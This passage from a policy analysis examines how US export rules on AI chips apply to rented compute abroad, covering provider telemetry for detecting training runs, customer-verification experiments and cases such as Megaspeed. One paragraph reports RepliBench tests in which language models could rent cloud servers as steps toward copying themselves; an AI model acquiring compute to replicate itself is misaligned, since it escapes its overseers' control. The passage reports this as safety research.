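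Under the January conditions, an independent laboratory has to test every shipment of chips before it leaves the United States, but the customer checks are left to the recipient in China. Like Note 3, the condition on those checks doesn't specify whether a signed statement from each customer would be enough. The word "rigorous" suggests that more is required, but companies could easily disagree about how much more.

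### Data centres in the United States

Chips in a US data centre haven't been exported, so section 744.24 doesn't apply to them. National Law Review points out that Note 3 refers to a "foreign data center" and that the preamble refers to data centres outside the United States. After the sale in month eight, the Singapore company could therefore move its work from Japan to Virginia and rent 1,000 H100s there without needing a licence under this section. Other controls, such as those on military uses, might still apply.

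One reason to leave US data centres out of the rule is that American authorities can serve the provider with a court order and cut off access to the chips, which they can't easily do in Japan. Another is Egan and Heim's argument for keeping Chinese customers on American clouds. That argument holds only if providers know who those customers are, and the identity checks proposed in 2024 have still not been adopted.

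### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country of items under US jurisdiction. A chip counts as an item, but it is disputed whether that power lets BIS regulate the service of renting the chip out.

WilmerHale describes the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, since it would regulate a service that companies outside the United States provide. The rule also departs from BIS's earlier advice on rented computing. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, and an opponent could argue in court that this support suggests BIS did not already have that authority.

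BIS can reasonably reply that export rules have long restricted what foreign buyers may do with American goods, and that a condition on renting out a chip is arguably one more such restriction. In the rule, BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. An agency can also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it has. BIS also claims that its rules have covered these rentals since 2023. That claim is harder to reconcile with its earlier advice, and providers that relied on that advice would presumably say so.

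The seller's duties look more likely to survive a court challenge than the provider's. A server maker that ships chips from California to Osaka is exporting them, so BIS can clearly ask what they are for. But when a Japanese company keeps renting those chips to a Singapore company whose shareholders have changed, BIS has to argue that a transfer has taken place. If a court rejected that argument, sellers might still have to ask about customer checks before each shipment, but the provider would have no duty under this rule to act on the share sale in month eight.

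Congress could settle the question by enacting the Remote Access Security Act. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, but WilmerHale still described it as a proposed law ten months later. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

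## What can a compute provider see that would prompt an update?

Under the November 2026 rule, the Japanese provider in the invented example must act once it knows that a Chinese group has bought its customer. From its own records, the provider can learn a lot about how the Singapore company uses the chips without reading the company's code or data, but much less about who owns the company, which is what changed in month eight.

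### What the provider's own records cover

Providers already collect most of the useful records for purposes such as billing, fraud prevention and maintenance. Heim and colleagues based this finding on providers' privacy policies and six interviews with large and small providers in late 2023 and early 2024. The table lists seven kinds of record and what might change in each after the sale.

| What the provider holds | Fact it mostly bears on | What might change after the sale |
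|---|---|---|
| Contract and account details | Identity, sometimes control | A new signatory, or a billing contact with the buyer's email address |
| Payment source | Identity, sometimes ownership | The buyer's head office starts paying the bills |
| Chip-hours | Use | The total rises because the buyer brings new projects |
| Cluster size and layout | Use | The customer asks for more chips or faster links between them |
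| Login locations | Identity, sometimes control | Administrators log in from Shenzhen |
| Network traffic | Use, sometimes who benefits | Large files go to addresses in China |
| Power use | Use | The customer switches from running finished models to training |

Customers can fake identity records much more easily than records of how much computing they use. Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can falsify much of the identity data, including names, billing addresses and internet addresses. In 2024, websites were already advertising AI-generated photos of fake identity documents. But a customer can hardly use 1,000 chips while appearing to use 100, because the provider counts them itself. Power and network patterns are harder to fake than identity data but easier to fake than chip counts, since a customer can disguise them if it accepts slower or more expensive computing.

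### A sale that leaves no trace

The Chinese buyer could take over the Singapore company without causing any of the events in the table's last column. Suppose it keeps the company's managers, engineers and bank account, and the engineers go on training the same kind of model on the same 1,000 chips. They send each finished model to a server in Singapore, and someone forwards it to Shenzhen from there.

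The buyer could avoid setting off a trigger without any special cunning, because many companies leave a new subsidiary alone for the first few months. For private acquisitions, *q*, the share of changes that triggers detect, could therefore be close to zero even at a provider with excellent monitoring software.

A provider can also easily overreact to innocent events. An engineer may log in from Shenzhen because she is visiting her parents, and a company may change banks to get a better interest rate. Treating each of these events as a sale would annoy many customers.

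The provider has to look outside its own systems to detect the sale itself. Britain's company register, for example, sends free email alerts when a company files a new document. A provider could subscribe to alerts for every large customer whose home register offers them, and search for news about the others. This would still be triggered updating, because nobody would reopen a customer's file until an alert arrived. It would miss some sales, such as the sale of a holding company two levels above the customer in a country whose register discloses little.

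### What chip use can and can't tell a provider

A provider can make the simplest inference from the customer's order alone. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network probably wants to train a large model. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours gives an upper limit on the size of any single run. The actual run is likely to be smaller. Egan and Heim note that experiments and revisions can push a developer's total computing to two to four times what the final run needs. The invented customer could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in two years, so its final run might use between 0.6 and 1.3 × 10²⁵.

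A provider can learn more by monitoring how the chips are used. In large-scale training, the chips stay about equally busy for weeks and exchange a lot of data with each other but little with the internet. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of how data centres affect power networks, training typically keeps thousands of chips near full power for several days to several months. When a finished model is run for users, known as inference, the load varies unpredictably.

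Heim and colleagues suggest combining these observations with the customer's declaration of what it plans to run. Software would check whether the chips' behaviour fits the declaration, and staff would investigate mismatches. If a customer had declared inference but began training, staff would call and might learn that the company has a new owner, which is one reason its plans might change.

The same approach might help a provider check whether a customer qualifies for the November 2026 rule's exemption for recommender systems. Heim and colleagues cite earlier work in which software told ten AI model designs apart with 95% accuracy. They doubt it would be as accurate in real data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the test workloads themselves, on only a few types of hardware. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could send an innocent customer's name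 to a regulator.

### Newer tests of training detection

Three teams published better results in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded, once a second, nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 test jobs on nine chip models, with at most eight chips working together. Their software correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second samples as training or something else. It identified 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

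They then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own software, for example by mixing training with inference or by slowing the chips down. In the last round, they gave the attacker the software's internal details, and some disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After they retrained the software on similar tricks, it caught between 43% and 87% of the disguised training it had not seen before. The software caught at least 99.6% of disguises that spread training over several chips.

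These tests suit compute rental fairly well, because one of the attackers the team considered was a cloud customer who controls its own software but not the machine. A customer that rents a whole bare-metal server controls more of the machine, and Heim and colleagues say providers find it harder to collect detailed readings from these servers.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured electricity from outside the chip, where the person running it can't falsify the reading. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

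They also tried four disguises, which cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. The best one updated only a small part of the model and hid those updates among long stretches of inference. A detector not trained on this disguise caught it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule for the brief dip in power that each update causes. A provider has the physical access this method needs, but fitting probes to 1,000 chips is much more work than fitting one.

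A single meter for a whole building may be enough to detect a large training run. Chips in training alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector for this rhythm in simulations. It detected undisguised training in at least 96% of five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows without training. The best disguise hid the rhythm in 73% of windows, but the detector still caught 87% of the runs using it within a day. In a small experiment on a real chip, that disguise nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model equally well. The main weakness is that the power data came from a simulated data centre. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the detector.

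None of the three teams tested its method on real customers' work. All three methods also rely on distinguishing training from inference, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that this may become harder as the two converge. Developers increasingly improve their models with methods that resemble inference.

Even a perfect detector would not reveal the sale in month eight, because the Singapore company trains models both before and after the sale, so its result would be the same each time.

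### How many alerts would be false?

Suppose 1,000 customers of a large cloud have declared that they will run only finished models, and ten of them are secretly training models. Once a month, the provider's software classifies each customer as training or not training, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly training | 10 | 0 | 10 |
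| Not training | 30 | 960 | 990 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The provider gets 40 alerts, and three quarters of them are false. In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, more than 97% of the flagged samples were training. The software is equally good in both cases, but most of their test jobs were training, compared with 1% of the customers here, so even a small error rate among the other 99% produces more false alerts than real ones.

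The figures are worse if the provider is looking for changes of ownership. If one of the ten began training because a Chinese group had bought it, the provider's staff would have to work through 40 alerts to find that sale. They would also miss any sale that didn't change how the customer used its compute.

Assuming one decision a month also understates the number of false alarms, because the 3.06% error rate applies to each 30-second sample. If the provider raised an alert for every suspicious sample, each innocent customer would cause about 88 false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combine evidence from many samples, which kept the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% over a whole day in their simulations.

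The provider can also require stronger evidence before the software raises an alert. If the software then flagged only 0.3% of innocent customers and still caught nine of the ten secret trainers, nine of the provider's 12 alerts a month would be correct. These numbers are assumptions, but Rahman and Tajdari expect a compute provider to want a stricter setting than a regulator would, to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

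### What a bank learns from a payment

In one of the earlier variations, the Singapore company stays independent but trains a model for a company in Shenzhen. The Singapore company's bank would see transfers arrive under the Shenzhen company's name. The compute provider would see 1,000 chips in use and a monthly payment from Singapore. The bank would have much better evidence about who benefits from the chips. If it became suspicious, it could report the payments to FinCEN, but it couldn't tell the compute provider about the report.

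Chip-hours are better evidence of quantity than bank payments are. The provider knows exactly how many chips a customer had and for how long, while a bank may not know what a payment bought if the customer calls it "consulting fees".

Banks also know more about what to look for. Their staff work from typologies, which are published descriptions of known schemes, such as a series of cash deposits just under $10,000. Authorities have built these up over decades of criminal cases. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets shared standards and lists high-risk countries. Compute providers have only the warning signs that Egan and Heim suggested and the red flags that BIS wrote for chip sellers. There seems to be no public collection of cases in which a customer's computing revealed a change of owner, so a provider would have to guess which patterns matter.

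A bank's suspicion about a customer can also reach investigators in other countries. Egan and Heim count 166 national agencies like FinCEN that exchange information through the Egmont Group. No similar network connects compute providers in Japan and Malaysia.

### Few customers are large enough to matter

Compute providers have a big advantage over banks because very few of their customers need close attention. Each customer above the November 2026 threshold would use at least 223 B300s, so the 5,080 that Datasection agreed to buy could serve at most 22 such customers at once. A provider with 100,000 H100s could serve at most 131.

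With 22 customers, the error rates in the example would produce about eight false alarms a year. An employee could investigate each one properly, and would probably know the customers by name. Heim and colleagues argue that with so few customers, a provider could copy the checks that banks reserve for their riskiest customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its owners.

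A provider this small could also do without the software. If it ordered a shareholder record for each large customer every month, it would have 264 records to read a year. It would then learn of most direct sales within weeks, even if the customer's computing had not changed.

The advantage is smaller for a government that worries about customers below the threshold. A large cloud may have thousands of customers who each rent a few dozen chips, and a restricted company could hide among them by opening accounts in several names. Egan and Heim expect providers to look for one company posing as several customers, and think providers probably already do this to enforce their terms of service.

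### Would customers accept being watched?

Cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers do. AI developers have good reason to want that promise kept, because their training schedules are trade secrets and their compute provider may also be a competitor. Google and Microsoft, for example, rent out chips and also build models. A developer would not want its provider's analysts to work out when its next model will be ready.

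The usual reply is that the provider already has these records and can use them without reading any code or data. Rahman and Tajdari call their method privacy-preserving for this reason. The label is largely fair for readings taken once a second, but physical measurements can reveal more than the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp list studies in which researchers used them to recover a model's design and even its parameters. A provider could reduce the risk by taking coarse readings, giving the analysis to a small separate team, and deleting what it doesn't need. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, instead of passing on all their measurements.

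Privacy law makes records containing personal data, such as an engineer's login history, harder to use than other records. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for each purpose for which it uses such data. A legal duty counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, so a US export rule wouldn't be enough by itself. The provider might instead argue that it has a legitimate interest in checking, but a European regulator could dispute that.

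European customers may also worry about where the information ends up. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States because it protected Europeans' privacy too weakly. They suggest that a provider could report a customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would then share some information with the US government.

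Even when a customer encrypts its work through confidential computing, the provider knows how many chips the customer has rented, for how long, and roughly how much electricity they use. Heim and colleagues hope that the same technology will eventually let customers prove particular facts about their work, such as which model they ran, without revealing anything else. Providers can't yet support such proofs for the detailed checks a regulator might want.

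These objections are weakest for the name and headquarters of a customer's ultimate parent, which are the details most important for export control. The regulation protects people's data, not companies', so it mostly doesn't cover these details, and a provider can look them up without learning anything about the customer's models. The names, birth dates and home addresses of individual owners need protection, but banks already handle the same details for the same companies.

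### Behind a reseller

A provider loses much of this information when it rents to a reseller. Suppose the Japanese provider rents 5,000 H100s to a reseller with 50 clients. The provider has one contract, one payer and one monthly usage total, and it may see logins only from the reseller's administrators. If one client doubles its use in the same month that two others leave, the total may hardly change.

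Power readings would still help somewhat. Kimpson and colleagues simulated training runs that shared a building's meter with other work, and detected every run even when it made up only a fifth of the computing load. A provider might therefore be able to tell that someone buying through the reseller was training a large model, but it would have to ask the reseller who it was.

If the reseller NauNau passes all of Datasection's chips to a single client, Datasection's records of chip-hours, traffic and power describe that client's work quite well and lack only its name. In general, the more clients a reseller has, the more the provider depends on the reseller's own monitoring, and a reseller may have less money and fewer staff for monitoring than a large cloud does.

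The provider could ask resellers for a separate account for each client above a certain size, so that it could see each client's use separately. Resellers would probably resist, because a provider that knows their clients could offer them a lower price directly.

### Sharing warnings

In month 12, the Japanese provider learns about the sale and closes the Singapore company's account. The next day the company applies to a provider in Malaysia and leaves its new parent company off the form. If the Japanese provider had warned the Malaysian provider, the Malaysian provider would have known what to ask. Such a warning is one of the few triggers that directly concern ownership, and it doesn't require monitoring the customer's computing.

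Sharing could also expose customers who split their work among providers. Heim and colleagues thought splitting would be difficult at large scale, because staying below a threshold set just above today's largest models would take more than ten providers. Their argument doesn't apply to the November 2026 rule, whose threshold is much lower. A restricted company could stay under it by using two or three unconnected providers. The chips would be less useful for training one large model than if they were all in one place, but they would work well for training several smaller ones.

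Private set intersection, which Egan and Heim recommend for comparing customer lists, only works if both lists identify the customer the same way. A company that applies through a new subsidiary will have a new name and registration number, so providers would need to compare the registration numbers of ultimate parents, or the passport numbers of individual owners. If a customer has lied about its parent to both providers, they will find no match.

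If the provider with 1,000 customers shared its 40 alerts as soon as they arrived, 30 innocent companies might be unable to rent chips from anyone. Providers should therefore share a warning only after investigating it, explain what they found, and give the customer a way to correct mistakes.

The main legal obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. Providers would risk violating it if they discussed prices or contract terms along with their warnings, and an agreement to refuse a customer together could look like an illegal boycott. Egan and Heim see cybersecurity as a hopeful precedent, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have stated that properly designed sharing of information about threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They want the Commerce Department to work with both agencies on similar guidance for compute, and suggest that Congress could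 protect providers by law if guidance isn't enough. Even with these steps, Japanese and Malaysian privacy law would determine whether a provider in Osaka may send an owner's passport number to one in Johor.

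## How often do false or outdated statements get through?

Nobody seems to have counted how many false customer statements are in compute providers' files. The closest measurements come from other industries. In experiments that began in 2010, political scientists emailed thousands of company-formation agents and banks, asked for services that should require proof of identity, and recorded what proof each firm requested.

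### Emails to company-formation agents

A company-formation agent registers companies for clients, often within days and for as little as a few hundred dollars. Under the Financial Action Task Force's standards, authorities must be able to trace each company to its real owner. In 2010 almost no company register recorded the real owner, so in practice the agent had to identify them.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents did so. Using web searches, they found 3,773 agents in 182 countries, nearly half of them in the United States, and sent 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants. The typical consultant wanted a company that would reduce his taxes, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents he would need.

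The researchers varied how risky the customer looked and randomly assigned the emails to agents. The ordinary customer lived in a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. A second lived in a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked in government procurement. A third was a citizen of a country such as Yemen and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, a combination chosen to match official warning signs of terrorist financing. Other emails offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the penalties for breaking the rules.

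The table shows how agents responded in the international sample, which included only 63 US firms.

| Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | Wanted certified photo ID | Wanted weaker ID | Wanted no ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,118 | 44.9% | 11.1% | 18.9% | 16.5% | 8.7% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6% | 8.4% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 8.9% |
| Terrorist-financing risk | 425 | 58.1% | 10.1% | 15.3% | 11.1% | 5.4% |
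| Offered extra money | 381 | 49.9% | 12.3% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 6.0% |
| Mentioned penalties | 383 | 49.6% | 7.6% | 15.9% | 19.3% | 7.6% |

Agents replied less often to the riskier customers, but those who did reply to a possible corrupt official were no more careful. About 19% of them asked for no identification, compared with 16% of those who replied to the ordinary customer. Mentioning penalties didn't make agents ask for better documents either.

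When the customer offered extra money, fewer agents asked for certified identification, as Findley and colleagues emphasise, but fewer also offered a company without asking for any identification. The money therefore didn't clearly make an anonymous company easier to get.

Across both samples, 22% of replies asked for no identification and another 26% asked for something weaker than a certified document. The remaining 52% includes refusals, and only about a quarter of the agents' replies asked for certified identification.

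American agents were the least demanding. Most never answered, but 41.5% of those who did asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Agents in tax havens were stricter than those in rich countries. On average, a customer would have had to email more than 25 agents in tax havens to find one that asked for no identification, compared with about ten in rich countries.

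A customer who wants to stay anonymous needs only one careless agent. In the international sample, 8.4% of emails led to an offer with no identification required. If agents decided independently, a customer who emailed 12 of them would have had a 65% chance of at least one such offer, and one who emailed 25 would have had an 89% chance. Far fewer companies can rent out 1,000 H100s at once, so a barred customer would run out of compute providers much sooner, though it would also need only one to accept.

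### The same test ten years later

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 emails and a new list of more than 6,000 agents. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the two rounds in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (2022).

| Response, as a share of all emails | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
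| Wanted weaker ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Governments tightened their ownership rules between the two rounds, but agents asked for certified identification less often in the second. Some of the decline may be due to differences between the two lists of agents, since some firms had closed, others had opened, and the second search was more thorough. The results, which Findley and colleagues describe as preliminary, provide no evidence that agents became more careful.

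Rules seem to have some effect. In the first round, agents in countries with stricter laws complied more often, but differences in the law accounted for only about 17% of the variation between countries. Agents in the United States complied much less often than expected given its laws.

These experiments are of limited use for judging signed statements because they measured how often firms relied on the customer's word when they should have asked for evidence. The researchers classed an agent that didn't ask for an identity document as breaking the rules, however many forms it asked the customer to sign. By that standard, a compute provider using the lightest know-your-customer design would fail even if it followed its own rule perfectly, because that design relies on the customer's word.

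They also ended before anyone handed over a document. The researchers never sent an agent a forged passport or a false declaration of ownership, so the results don't show how many false documents agents would have caught.

### Emails to 5,000 banks

Banks have more staff than company-formation agents and face stricter supervision and larger fines. Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested banks separately, this time using real shell companies. They set these up in countries with different reputations and asked roughly 5,000 banks to open accounts for them. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021) describes the design and an early analysis.

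The low-risk companies came from Australia and New Zealand. Others came from the United States, Britain, the tax havens of the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, and two countries with a reputation for corruption, Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh. A trust in Pakistan was meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Half the emails contained only the basic request, and the rest added a sentence or two, for example about international standards or the owner's wish to remain secret. The emails also put the company's recent business at more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, to test whether banks would relax the rules for a richer customer.

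The researchers counted a bank as compliant if it was willing to open the account but wanted proof of the owner's identity. Banks answered 3,532 of the 15,563 emails, or 22.7%. Most of the failures to reply probably had nothing to do with risk, since about 75% of banks had also ignored an earlier, harmless question about their services. The researchers telephoned 95 of the banks that had not replied and couldn't get through to most of them.

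Banks mostly treated risky companies only slightly differently from other companies. Before publishing the results, the researchers asked 116 scholars to predict them, and the scholars expected large differences. Banks were more likely to refuse a company linked to Pakistan or one whose owner insisted on secrecy, but they rarely responded to risk by asking for more evidence. The size of the customer's business made no significant difference.

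In the 2021 draft, the researchers called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". Their later description is somewhat less harsh: the abstract of Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?*, which accompanies the published article, calls banks "moderately responsive to risk", though the effects are still small. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow fixed routines with new customers instead of weighing up each one.

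A bank that demanded the owner's passport from every company, regardless of risk, would still comply with the identity rule. The more worrying result for compute is that about a third of the replies asking for identity documents didn't specify that they had to be the owner's, so the person writing on a company's behalf could have sent her own. A compute provider would make the same mistake if it checked the passport of the director who signs the form but learned nothing about the shareholders.

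These banks were answering emails from strangers, whereas a compute provider negotiating a $35 million contract has weeks to ask questions. The provider could therefore easily be careless less often than the banks, which sent 22 careless replies in 100. Neither experiment tested whether outdated statements get through, because the researchers stopped at the first exchange and never changed a company's owners to see whether anyone noticed.

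### The British register

Since 2016, British companies have had to name the people who control them on a public register. For years, the register accepted whatever they entered. Findley and colleagues found entries for a "Mr XXXXXX" and for a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven". The register covered several million companies, and in 2018 the campaign group Global Witness counted about 4,000 listed controllers under two years old.

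Many of the people listed as infants are probably adults who mistyped their year of birth. The count is evidence that nobody was checking the entries, but it doesn't measure how many are false. A careful liar would enter a real adult with an ordinary name and address, and a search for impossible entries would miss this, so the share of false entries could be much higher than the share that look absurd.

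Since 18 November 2025, Britain has required new company directors and controllers to prove their identity, with a one-year transition period for existing ones. These checks should remove fictitious people from the register but, like a bank's passport check, they can't detect a real person who is standing in for someone else.

The number of people who pass the new checks therefore doesn't measure whether the ownership entries have become more accurate. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of companies' entries with share purchase agreements, bank files or court records. A compute provider checking a British customer should treat the register as evidence that a named person exists, but look elsewhere for evidence that the person controls the company.

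### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-known case of suspected Chinese access to restricted chips through a compute provider. It began as an offshore unit of the Chinese games company 7Road. It bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors*.

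The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. The newspaper called this "not necessarily illegal", though it could be unlawful if Megaspeed was acting for a Chinese company. US officials were also examining whether some of the chips had gone to China itself, which would violate US export law.

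Megaspeed denies all the allegations. According to Thairath Online, Nvidia found no evidence that chips had been diverted and described Megaspeed as wholly owned and operated outside China, with no Chinese shareholders.

US investigators acted without waiting for Megaspeed to update a form. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring picked up suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges when they described the case publicly in November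 2026.

A truthful signed statement might not have stopped any of this. If Nvidia is right about the shareholders, Megaspeed could have truthfully signed that no Chinese company owned it, without mentioning its origins at 7Road, because a form about current owners doesn't cover former ones. A better form might require the company to name its owners over the past three years and whoever paid for the chips. Those answers wouldn't prove that anyone in China controlled Megaspeed, but they would give a seller a reason to ask whether anyone did.

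Megaspeed's own customers could also have signed statements. If one of them was headquartered in China, a truthful statement would have revealed that, but it's unclear whether Megaspeed would have had to turn that customer away. A statement about ownership wouldn't have addressed the suspected shipments to China, because it doesn't cover where the chips go. A separate promise not to move the chips would have prevented shipments only by a company that intended to keep the promise.

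### Rentals that needed no lie

Other Chinese companies seem to have rented chips abroad fairly openly. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, planned to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia through the telecoms company Indosat. Even if each chip counted as only one H100, the total would be about three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule.

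A truthful form from INF Tech would have listed a Shanghai address. At the time, companies generally understood US rules to allow such rentals, so Indosat could have read the form and still rented out the chips. The same applies to Tencent's reported use of Datasection's chips in Japan, which the Financial Times called legal.

In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*, she accused the Commerce Department of leaving this route open despite warnings. She was criticising what the government allowed, and companies can use an open route without deceiving a provider.

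The table separates the legal question from the question of what a signature could have done.

| Case | Legal position at the time | What a truthful statement would have revealed | Would it have stopped the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed serving users in China | Not necessarily illegal | No Chinese shareholders in Megaspeed, according to Nvidia | Probably not |
| Megaspeed's chips allegedly moving to China | Illegal without a licence | The destination, if the form asked for it | Yes, but a smuggler would lie |
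| INF Tech in Indonesia | Generally thought legal | A headquarters in Shanghai | No |
| Tencent in Japan | Reportedly legal | A Chinese parent company | No |

BIS now says its rules have covered such rentals since 2023, so a court might view their legality differently. Even then, these cases wouldn't be evidence that signed statements fail, because no published account establishes that a customer lied on a statement or let one go out of date.

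Past rentals also don't show that statements work. Until November 2026, a Chinese company had little reason to hide its headquarters from a foreign provider, but now it can lose access to the chips if it answers truthfully. More companies will probably be willing to lie, and past rentals can't show how many more.

A planned data centre in Malaysia may provide an early test. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell' list*, the New York Times reported that the site, known as A201, would open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers and supply a Chinese technology company. If that is correct, a truthful answer about the customer would probably lead to a licence application, and a false one would be hard to maintain after so much publicity, though smaller customers get less press coverage.

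### An alleged lie about the end user

A case in Singapore does concern a false statement, though about chips that people bought rather than rented. In March 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud (Fortune, 2025). The country's law minister said the accused had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment, according to the South China Morning Post. The Dell and Super Micro servers went from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and the government didn't know where they went after that.

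If the charges are correct, the suppliers asked the right question, got a false answer and shipped the servers. Prosecutors were able to charge the men over that answer, but the servers had already left Singapore. A provider that had rented out the same machines could have switched them off.

The Justice and Commerce Departments count 17 people charged in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling under the current administration. That figure can't be used to estimate how often smugglers succeed, because it leaves out everyone the investigators missed and no one knows how many honest sales to compare it with.

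### Fraudulent accounts at AI developers

AI developers have better evidence of customers getting around a ban. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has also barred companies that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic accused them of using the answers to train their own models.

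These are Anthropic's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence. If the numbers are right, the accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. The barred companies passed the account-opening checks thousands of times, and Anthropic caught the accounts later from the way they were used. This gives some support for monitoring and shows that the initial checks worked poorly.

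The number doesn't apply directly to compute. Opening an account with an AI developer takes minutes and costs little, so a company that loses one can open another. A customer can't open 24,000 accounts for 1,000 H100s each without being noticed. But someone who wanted a few chips at a time from a large cloud would face checks much more like an AI developer's. The light design would also treat each new account as a new customer with a clean record.

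The 24,000 accounts are also only those that Anthropic found. Nobody can calculate the share of false applications that succeeded without knowing how many accounts it missed and how many applicants it turned away.

### Forged documents and AI agents

A provider that asks for identity documents may receive fake ones. In 2024 a reporter at the technology news site 404 Media used an AI-generated image of an identity document to pass a check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. This single case shows that the check could fail, but not how often it did.

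Even a low failure rate can be a problem if applicants can keep trying. If each provider's check accepted 2% of forgeries, someone who submitted one to each of 50 providers would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Providers could reduce the risk by sharing warnings about forgeries, or by getting company documents directly from the register that issued them.

An AI system might also try to rent computing power for itself, which was one of Egan and Heim's reasons for requiring a real legal person behind each account. In 2025 researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tested language models on RepliBench, a set of tasks covering the steps a model would need to copy itself. The models could rent and set up cloud servers but struggled with know-your-customer checks. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so that result is a poor guide to what they can do at the end of 2026.

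Forgery matters less for the invented Singapore company, whose documents are genuine both before and after the sale in month eight.

### What nobody has measured

None of this evidence supplies the numbers in the earlier calculations, and there seems to be no published estimate of *p*, the share of applicants for computing power who are barred, or of *r*, the share of barred applicants who would give up because they had to sign. A provider could learn something about *r* by requiring signatures in some countries before others and counting how many applicants dropped out. But it wouldn't know which of them were barred and which were eligible but put off by the paperwork.

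The rate at which customers become barred, *L*, should be easier to estimate. Company registers and news reports record many acquisitions, so researchers could take a list of technology companies in Singapore and Malaysia and count how many gained a Chinese parent company each year. They would miss some private sales, but the result would be better than the 5% assumed earlier. The share of changes that triggers detect, *q*, is harder to estimate because researchers would need to know about the changes the provider missed.

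A file audit would be the most direct way to measure false and outdated statements together. An auditor would pick customers at random, get their shareholder records from an independent source, and compare those records with the statements the customers had signed. If 300 randomly chosen files contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1%. The audit would still miss lies that the shareholder records repeat, such as naming a nominee as the owner of shares held for someone else.

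A specialised provider with 22 large customers could check all of them instead of a sample. Many foreign providers should be doing something similar before the transition period in the November 2026 rule ends on 17 February 2027. They will presumably find some customers whose files leave out a parent company in a restricted country. If BIS asked them how many files they had checked and how many were wrong, it would have the first real error rate for compute.

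## What reason does a provider have to verify?

A provider that checks a customer's signed statement pays for the check and, if the customer turns out to be barred, loses the business. In return, it avoids the risk of a penalty. A simple model shows when checking is worthwhile.

### When a check pays for itself

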